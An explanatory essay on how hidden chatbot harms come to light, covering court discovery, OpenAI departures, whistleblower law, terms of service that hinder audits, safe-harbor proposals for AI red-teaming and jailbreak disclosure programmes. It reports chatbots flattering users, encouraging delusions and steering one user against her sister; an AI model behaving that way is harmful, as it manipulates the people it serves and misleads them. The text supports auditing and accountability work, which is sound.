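The Facebook Files are only a partial model for finding harms that satisfied users don't report. Facebook's researchers could discover harm by asking teenagers, many of whom said that Instagram made them feel bad but that they could not stop using it. The same questions may not reveal the harm to someone whose chatbot has persuaded her that her sister is selfish, because she may be happy with the chatbot.

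### How lawsuits bring documents out

Lawsuits can make internal documents public without an employee leaking them. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, and a court can order a company to comply. The documents usually stay confidential at first, but lawyers quote them in court filings, and a judge may then allow the public to read those passages.

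School districts that are suing Meta and other companies obtained records of a 2020 experiment. Horwitz (2025) reports in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* that Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week. These people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. A later version of the story, Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), mentions only Facebook. The school districts allege that Meta then cancelled further work and privately dismissed the results as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company, although its own staff considered them valid. Meta says it stopped the research because the method was flawed.

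Meta's objection has some merit, because people know whether they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it causes depression may expect to feel better and report that they do. The same problem affects Zhao and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT users. But Meta could have tested its explanation with further research, and outsiders could have judged it if they had seen the study. The documents behind the filing were not public when Horwitz wrote, and Meta opposed their release.

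Legal discovery has also revealed internal disputes about chatbots. In January 2026, New Mexico's attorney general published internal Meta messages as part of a lawsuit over child safety. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes how safety staff objected to companions that could have romantic or sexual conversations. One employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls", but the managers in charge of AI had refused and said the decision was Mark Zuckerberg's.

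The filing contained no messages written by Zuckerberg, so the evidence of what he decided is second-hand. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively and noted that other messages described him as wanting to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. Both sides quoted from the same small collection, and a reader would need the surrounding messages to know which description was fairer.

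Lawsuits rarely uncover a problem by themselves. Private lawyers exposed only 3 percent of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. Someone must first have enough evidence to sue, which most satisfied chatbot users will never have. A state attorney general can sometimes sue without an injured customer, so these cases are a more promising way to uncover hidden harms. But if the parties settle early, as Character.AI and Google did with Sewell Setzer's mother, the public may never see the documents that a trial would have produced.

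### Two departures from OpenAI

Some insiders have warned about harms before there was evidence of them. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned in February 2026 as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for *The New York Times*, she wrote that she did not consider advertising unethical. She thought the first advertisements would probably follow OpenAI's rules, but feared that the need for revenue would later push the company to break them. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she thought advertisers could use this information to manipulate them.

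Hitzig's essay is best read as a prediction about incentives, informed by her work on how OpenAI built and priced its models. She did not claim that ChatGPT was already favouring advertisers' products, and she offered no evidence that OpenAI had broken its promise to keep advertisements from altering ChatGPT's answers. Auditors can test her prediction by saving ChatGPT's answers about products now and comparing them with its answers in later years.

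The other departure is harder to interpret. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, in January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT have erotic conversations, and had told colleagues she worried about its effects on users and whether the company could keep it from teenagers.

OpenAI said it had dismissed Beiermeister for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The public has not seen the evidence behind either account. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but she could also have been dismissed for an unrelated reason. Her concerns about adult mode may be sound whichever account is true.

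Cases like this may discourage other employees even if the company acted properly, because colleagues can't see the evidence either. They know only that someone objected to a launch and then lost her job.

### What the law protects

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". A few weeks earlier, reporters had revealed that OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign a promise never to criticise it. The company had since said it would not enforce those terms. The signatories asked AI companies to drop such agreements, create anonymous ways to report risks, and allow employees to go public if those channels failed.

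They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They listed manipulation among those risks. Later laws and proposals have only partly closed that gap in protection.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report a "catastrophic risk" from the most powerful models or a violation of the law itself. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a particular kind of danger, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The protection covers only employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a member of OpenAI's tone team might not qualify. It applies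 to reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not to the press.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover many more people and problems, but Congress had not passed it as of November 2026. It would protect employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to their managers, regulators or Congress.

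In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law in many fields, including consumer protection, product safety and privacy. The AI Act extends this protection to workers who report breaches of the Act. Workers can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or immediately in some cases, such as imminent danger to the public. They are protected even if they are mistaken, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true.

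The differences are clearest when an employee discovers something short of a catastrophe. The judgments in this table are estimates because courts have not decided such cases.

| | Answers lean slightly towards a fuel tax | Flattery keeps users talking longer | Advertisers secretly pay for recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Probably none | Only with evidence of a serious danger to health | Probably, because hidden advertising can break federal consumer law |
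| EU rules | Only if the slant breaks EU law | Only if it breaks EU law, such as the ban on harmful manipulation | Probably, under consumer law |

An employee with evidence of secret advertising has the strongest legal position because the practice is probably illegal. Such evidence might also be more likely to leak, because salespeople, engineers and lawyers would all have to know about the advertising. If 20 people knew and each had an independent 5 percent chance of telling someone, the chance that at least one did would be 64 percent. If only three people understood that a training change had made the chatbot more flattering, the same odds would give a 14 percent chance.

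The phrase "substantial and specific danger" may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. It comes from the law that protects American government employees, and courts applying it consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling *The Washington Post* in 2003 that there were too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. In 2011, the board that hears such cases decided that the law protected her statements. One of them linked fewer patrols to more traffic accidents, and she did not have to identify a particular driver who was hurt because of the shortage.

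An employee could use similar reasoning about a chatbot that made psychotic episodes more common. She would need solid evidence, such as a measured effect, and a harm that everyone recognises. A two-point shift in support for a fuel tax endangers no one's health, so an employee who reported it would probably have no protection under any of these rules if the company had broken no law.

There is a good argument for leaving it that way. If employees could disclose any influence they disliked, opponents of a fuel tax could leak private documents whenever the chatbot gave an answer favourable to it, and companies might stop letting staff discuss such questions freely. A narrower rule could protect employees who tell a regulator that the company has measured a substantial influence on users and concealed it. The regulator could then decide whether the public needed to know, without treating every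 political slant as an emergency.

Dyck and colleagues favour paying people who report corporate fraud, because rewards seemed to work in healthcare without producing too many frivolous claims. Rewards for reporting lawful persuasion would be harder to design, since there would be no stolen money to fund them.

### When the company has not looked

Legal protection for whistleblowers doesn't help if the company has no record of the harm. When OpenAI released HH in April 2025, none of the tests it used for launch decisions specifically tracked sycophancy. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Until its research with MIT, the company had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT. An employee who copied every file in early 2025 could have exposed the tone team's doubts and the A/B results,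 but not the number of people whose delusions ChatGPT was encouraging.

The A/B test could have measured some of the influence. If OpenAI had given HH and the older version to 100,000 users each and a tenth of them had answered a survey, it would have had about 10,000 answers per group, enough to detect the two-point shift in opinion described earlier. OpenAI recorded whether people liked the replies, which version they preferred and how they used it, none of which shows whether their beliefs had changed.

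OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and begun searching conversations for signs of distress. These methods, like the log studies that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, can still miss what happens to users after a conversation ends.

Leaks and lawsuits may also give companies a reason not to look for harm. A study that finds harm can end up in a newspaper or in court, while a company that never did the study can say it knew of no problem. In records the school districts obtained, one Meta employee compared staying silent about bad findings to tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes, and a cautious lawyer might conclude from such a record that the company should not have done the research.

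An insider can at least reveal that a company hasn't tested for a harm. Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. If an OpenAI employee had disclosed in early 2025 that the company was about to launch an update without testing it for sycophancy, outside auditors would have known to test for it the day the update came out.

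## Contract terms, account bans and legal protection for outside researchers

An auditor who wants to test ChatGPT or Claude on the day a new version comes out must first accept the company's terms of service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect in January, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect the previous October. Both prohibit several ordinary ways of testing a chatbot.

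| Audit practice | OpenAI's terms | Anthropic's terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registering an invented person | Users must "provide accurate and complete information" | Users must give "correct, current, and complete Account information" |
| Running the chat app with a script | Users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" | No access "through automated or non-human means" without an API key or permission |
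| Getting around safeguards to provoke harmful replies | Users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | Users may not bypass "any of our systems or protective measures" |

OpenAI can suspend or delete an account that breaks its terms, so a tester who registers as an invented 13-year-old risks losing the account. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18, so a tester who wants to see how Claude treats a child has to open an adult account and mention the child's age in conversation, as a real child might. Neither company expressly forbids telling the chatbot an invented story, such as one about a quarrel with a sister. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to deceive a person, but a tester who invents such a story deceives only the chatbot.

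The rule against scripts could affect volunteers as well as researchers. Princeton's browser extension sent questions to ChatGPT through participants' own accounts, and OpenAI could treat that as extracting replies programmatically. OpenAI holds users responsible for everything that happens on their accounts, so it could have banned the participants, who would then have lost their chat histories.

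Both companies let software query their models through an API, so an auditor can ask about the fuel tax thousands of times without breaking the rule on scripts. But the API leaves out the registered age and the memory of earlier chats, which an auditor needs to learn what a particular kind of user sees.

The rule against bypassing safeguards is a bigger obstacle to testing whether chatbots help with weapons than to testing for flattery, which an auditor can look for in ordinary conversation. Tests that involve self-harm are riskier than tests for flattery. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit using its services for the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and a tester can't be sure that OpenAI would make an exception for her.

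Anthropic's terms also include a much broader clause, which prohibits conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, that could cover an accurate report that Claude flatters its users. Anthropic may never use the clause that way, and a court might not let it, but a university's lawyers would have to consider the possibility. Users who break the terms must also compensate Anthropic for the resulting losses, including reasonable legal fees.

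### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

Companies often promise not to sue people who look for security holes in their systems, as long as those people follow certain rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar promise, a two-part "safe harbor", for people who test AI models for other faults.

A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. Without one, American companies could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, or under a copyright law against getting around technical locks. A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts. A company that promised only not to sue could still end a study by closing the accounts.

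Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had legal safe harbors, but these covered mainly security research. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though the researchers still found its scope unclear. The researchers found an appeals process for suspended accounts only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic's terms now mention one too.

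"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. It withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, so readers can't judge whether the companies had other reasons. The only case it describes is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation while he was investigating whether it plagiarised images, and he spent hundreds of dollars on new accounts.

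The evidence that these policies deter research is weaker. It comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do such work. They acknowledge that this leaves out anyone the terms had already discouraged. The rules evidently don't stop everyone, since the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Common Sense Media both tested ChatGPT with fictional teenage users and published their findings.

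A company's promise would not prevent a criminal prosecution, which was Sandvig and colleagues' main worry about sock puppet audits. Sandvig and other researchers later challenged the computer-crime law in court, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate that law. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't mention research on flattery or bad advice.

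More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. In Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), some of the same researchers reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

### Facebook, X and OpenAI against their critics

Facebook's dispute with New York University shows why a promise not to sue may not be enough to protect researchers. The university's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. In October 2020, Facebook told the researchers to stop. In August 2021, it disabled their accounts, which cut off their access to Facebook's archive of advertisements.

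Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to share it, and cited its obligations under an FTC privacy order. The researchers replied that they collected advertisements and advertisers' names, not private information about users. An FTC official then wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook conceded that the order had not forced it to suspend the accounts, but the letter did not restore the researchers' access. Facebook had cut off that access without suing, so only a technical safe harbor, which protects researchers' accounts from suspension, would have helped.

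In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, accusing it of collecting posts in breach of X's terms and improperly using another organisation's login to an analysis tool. X said the group then used selected data to scare off advertisers, costing X tens of millions of dollars. The Center said that Elon Musk, X's owner, was trying to silence it for reporting on hate speech. The court dismissed the case, according to The Yeshiva World's *As White House Pledges to Fight Antisemitism, Antisemitism Researcher Faces Deportation*. The judge concluded in March 2024 that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X said it would appeal.

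X sued the Center for breach of contract rather than defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. A company can claim that a researcher broke its rules even if everything she published was true. A legal safe harbor would rule out such a claim from the start. The Center won without one, but only after nearly eight months in court.

The third dispute arose in 2025 over subpoenas (legal demands for documents) rather than testing. While defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI sent them to several nonprofit groups that had criticised its plans to restructure as a more conventional company. One was Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy had delivered the subpoena to his home and that it also demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill. OpenAI replied that Encode had supported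 Musk's position in court, and said it wanted to know who was funding the group. Calvin said he had refused to provide the messages and that OpenAI never responded to his objection.

OpenAI had a plausible reason to look for links to Musk, but that reason hardly explains a demand for messages about a state bill. A safe harbor for testing wouldn't have prevented the subpoenas, because they weren't based on a claim that anyone had broken ChatGPT's terms. The subpoenas are still a warning to any group that collects donated chat histories, since a company could demand those too. The group could object, but it would need a lawyer, and donors might not expect a court to have a say in who reads their chats.

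### The attempt to deport Imran Ahmed

Governments can also put pressure on researchers. In December 2025, the US State Department announced visa bans against campaigners it accused of censorship, and a senior official identified Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, as one of them. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *He researches antisemitism for a living* (2026) points out that Ahmed was a permanent resident, so he no longer had a visa to revoke. He had received no formal notice that the government wanted to end his residency.

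Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the campaigners had organised efforts to pressure American platforms to censor views they opposed, according to Dawn's *Deportation of UK social media campaigner blocked* (2025). Ahmed, one of the campaigners, said his work was to protect children online and fight antisemitism. He sued, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him without a hearing.

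On 8 September 2026, another judge, Loretta Preska, dismissed his lawsuit. Singh and Raymond (2026), in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*, report that she thought he "very well may have valid causes of action" but had no jurisdiction over his constitutional claims because of a recent appeals court ruling. The dismissal could allow the government to detain him, though Preska said she would leave the earlier restraining order in effect. The Center for Countering Digital Hate says in *We will not be silenced* (2026) that the government is trying to deport him over his work on online safety.

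The government's complaint was about social media, not the Center's tests of ChatGPT. But many people who study chatbots in the United States are not citizens. They may wonder whether a critical report could affect their right to stay, and an AI company can't protect them from that.

### Objections to protecting testers

Companies worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on conduct, so anyone who claimed to be a researcher but broke the law or ignored the rules would lose it. They suggest that researchers register their names, institutions, topics and plans in advance. If the company's software flagged an account, staff could then check whether the messages were part of a registered study.

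Registration would also reduce the work for staff. Suppose a company bans 100,000 accounts a month, 100 of them belonging to genuine researchers. If only 1 percent of the other banned users claimed to be researchers, staff would have to sort 999 false claims from 100 true ones. If the company considered only studies registered before the ban, it could reject most of the false claims immediately. Longpre and colleagues also suggest that universities or nonprofit groups vet researchers for the company. Ideally, an independent reviewer would decide appeals against bans within a set time, such as 30 days.

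Vetting by institutions could exclude some of the people who have found the most harms. A freelance reporter, for example, has no university to vouch for her. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that a company might choose only a few partners or leave out its critics.

Registration creates a more serious problem for audits of subtle persuasion, because the proposed form includes the researcher's API key, which would let the company identify the test conversations. Volkswagen had to write software to detect emissions tests, but an AI company could just check the list of registered keys and give those accounts better answers. An independent body could prevent this by keeping the forms sealed and opening one only after the company had banned an account. The auditor might lose a few days of testing while the body confirmed her registration, but the company would not know about her other accounts.

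Privacy is a weaker objection to test accounts than to opening a company's logs, because a tester who talks to a chatbot under an invented identity doesn't read anyone else's messages. Browser extensions raise harder privacy questions, since a volunteer's screen can show information about other people. Longpre and colleagues would require researchers who come across private data to stop testing, report it and delete their copies.

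They also borrow a rule from computer security that researchers keep a flaw secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days, while the company fixes it. The delay makes sense for a trick that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, because criminals could use it, but not for a finding that a chatbot flatters people, which nobody can use to attack its users. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update of April 2025 within days, so an auditor who waited 90 days would have published long after users stopped seeing it. A short notice period would give the company enough time to correct factual errors, a chance Common Sense Media gave OpenAI by showing it a draft.

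Longpre and colleagues say their proposal needs to engage more with counterarguments and needs more evidence about its effects. No company has adopted it in full, so nobody knows how often people would abuse it.

### Where to report a flattering chatbot

A researcher who finds a fault also needs somewhere to report it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a follow-up paper by 34 authors that proposes a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who follow the rules, and a central office that would send each report to every company affected. Similar models often share the same faults, so a fault found in one chatbot may matter to the makers of several others. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*, the paper also urges governments to prioritise buying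 AI systems that outsiders can evaluate.

Researchers use the form to explain how to reproduce the fault, and Longpre and Appel recommend stating how often it appears. Frequency is useful in reports of flattery because a screenshot of one fawning reply proves little. A report that a chatbot took the user's side in 40 of 100 quarrels before an update and 80 of 100 after it would give the company something to investigate.

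*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes a working version of the form, called FLARE-AI. It has six required questions and accepts reports of any kind of flaw. When it launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Anthropic and Google advised on its design, but that doesn't commit either company to act on the reports.

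The companies' own reporting channels mostly cover other dangers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite way to report jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Both companies pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic has a more open programme for jailbreaks that help with computer attacks. Anyone can report one without signing such an agreement, and can publish after agreeing on the timing with the company.

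Barton-Cooper and Gleave work on testing AI models, so they have a professional interest in better access. Their account still shows that these programmes offer little to someone who studies persuasion. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) run programmes for reporting security flaws that exclude complaints about what their models say, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for weapons-related reports would not accept a report about emotional dependence.

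Google argues that such programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google's argument is stronger for flattery, which a company can't remove by blocking a phrase. But companies have good reason to accept reports early when a problem takes a long time to fix. Google instead directs people to tools inside the product, such as a thumbs-down button, which a satisfied user has no reason to press.

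Since the first safe-harbor proposal, OpenAI has extended its legal promise, Anthropic has opened its programme on computer attacks, and both have promised to give embedded evaluators access. These measures help, but none guarantees that a reporter or academic can test a chatbot in good faith from an ordinary account without losing it.

### The attorneys general's letter

American state officials have asked for broader access. On 9 December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" replies (Friedman, 2025, *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*). The companies included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Character.AI's owner.

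The letter asked the companies to allow independent audits that state and federal regulators could review, PYMNTS reports. Storyboard18 adds that the auditors could include academics and civil society groups, who should be able to test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. The request for testing before release goes further than the safe-harbor proposal, which covers products already on the market.

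The letter did not have the force of law, although Storyboard18 describes the audits as mandatory. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs in face of Trump EO* quotes the letter's conclusion, where the officials "respectfully urge" the companies to take the problem seriously. The request has some weight because attorneys general can sue companies under existing state laws, and the letter warned that some chatbot replies might already break those laws.

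The attorneys general also asked companies to tell people "promptly, clearly, and directly" if a chatbot had given them harmful sycophantic or delusional replies. This would warn satisfied users who had never thought to ask, such as a woman whom a chatbot had persuaded that her sister was selfish.

Deciding whom to warn is difficult because even a fairly accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. A company that sent a warning for every alarm would worry many people whose conversations were harmless, and users might soon ignore the warnings. An independent audit could measure the error rate before the company sent any.

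### What protection would add to a persuasion audit

A technical safe harbor would help auditors of subtle persuasion mainly in long tests, because a three-month-old account in which the chatbot remembers a history of family quarrels is much harder to replace than one opened yesterday.

Bans can also distort the results. Suppose an auditor runs 50 test accounts for 12 weeks, and half of them develop disturbing conversations. The company's software bans 10 percent of the remaining disturbing accounts each week and none of the others. The share of disturbing accounts that survive would be:

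0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

About seven of the 25 disturbing accounts would be left, along with all 25 ordinary ones. If the auditor examined only these accounts, she would find disturbing conversations in 22 percent of them instead of 50 percent. She could avoid that mistake by saving transcripts as she went and counting the banned accounts separately. But she still wouldn't know what the chatbot would have said in later weeks, which may matter most.

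The bans might be a good sign, since the company would be cutting off conversations that had gone wrong. An auditor should therefore report how many accounts the company banned and how long each had lasted. With a safe harbor, she could ask the company to keep some accounts open to see how the conversations developed when the software failed to notice them.

A legal safe harbor would probably matter most to small organisations. A large newspaper can afford lawyers, but an advocacy group with five employees might drop a study after one threatening letter. The safe harbor would need to cover breach of contract as well as computer-crime and copyright law, because an auditor who opens an account under an invented identity has clearly broken the terms of service.

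Neither promise would require the company to disclose anything. A protected auditor could show that ChatGPT encouraged a fictional user to stop speaking to her sister, and that it did so more often after an update. The auditor would still need the company's logs to learn how many real users had received the same advice.
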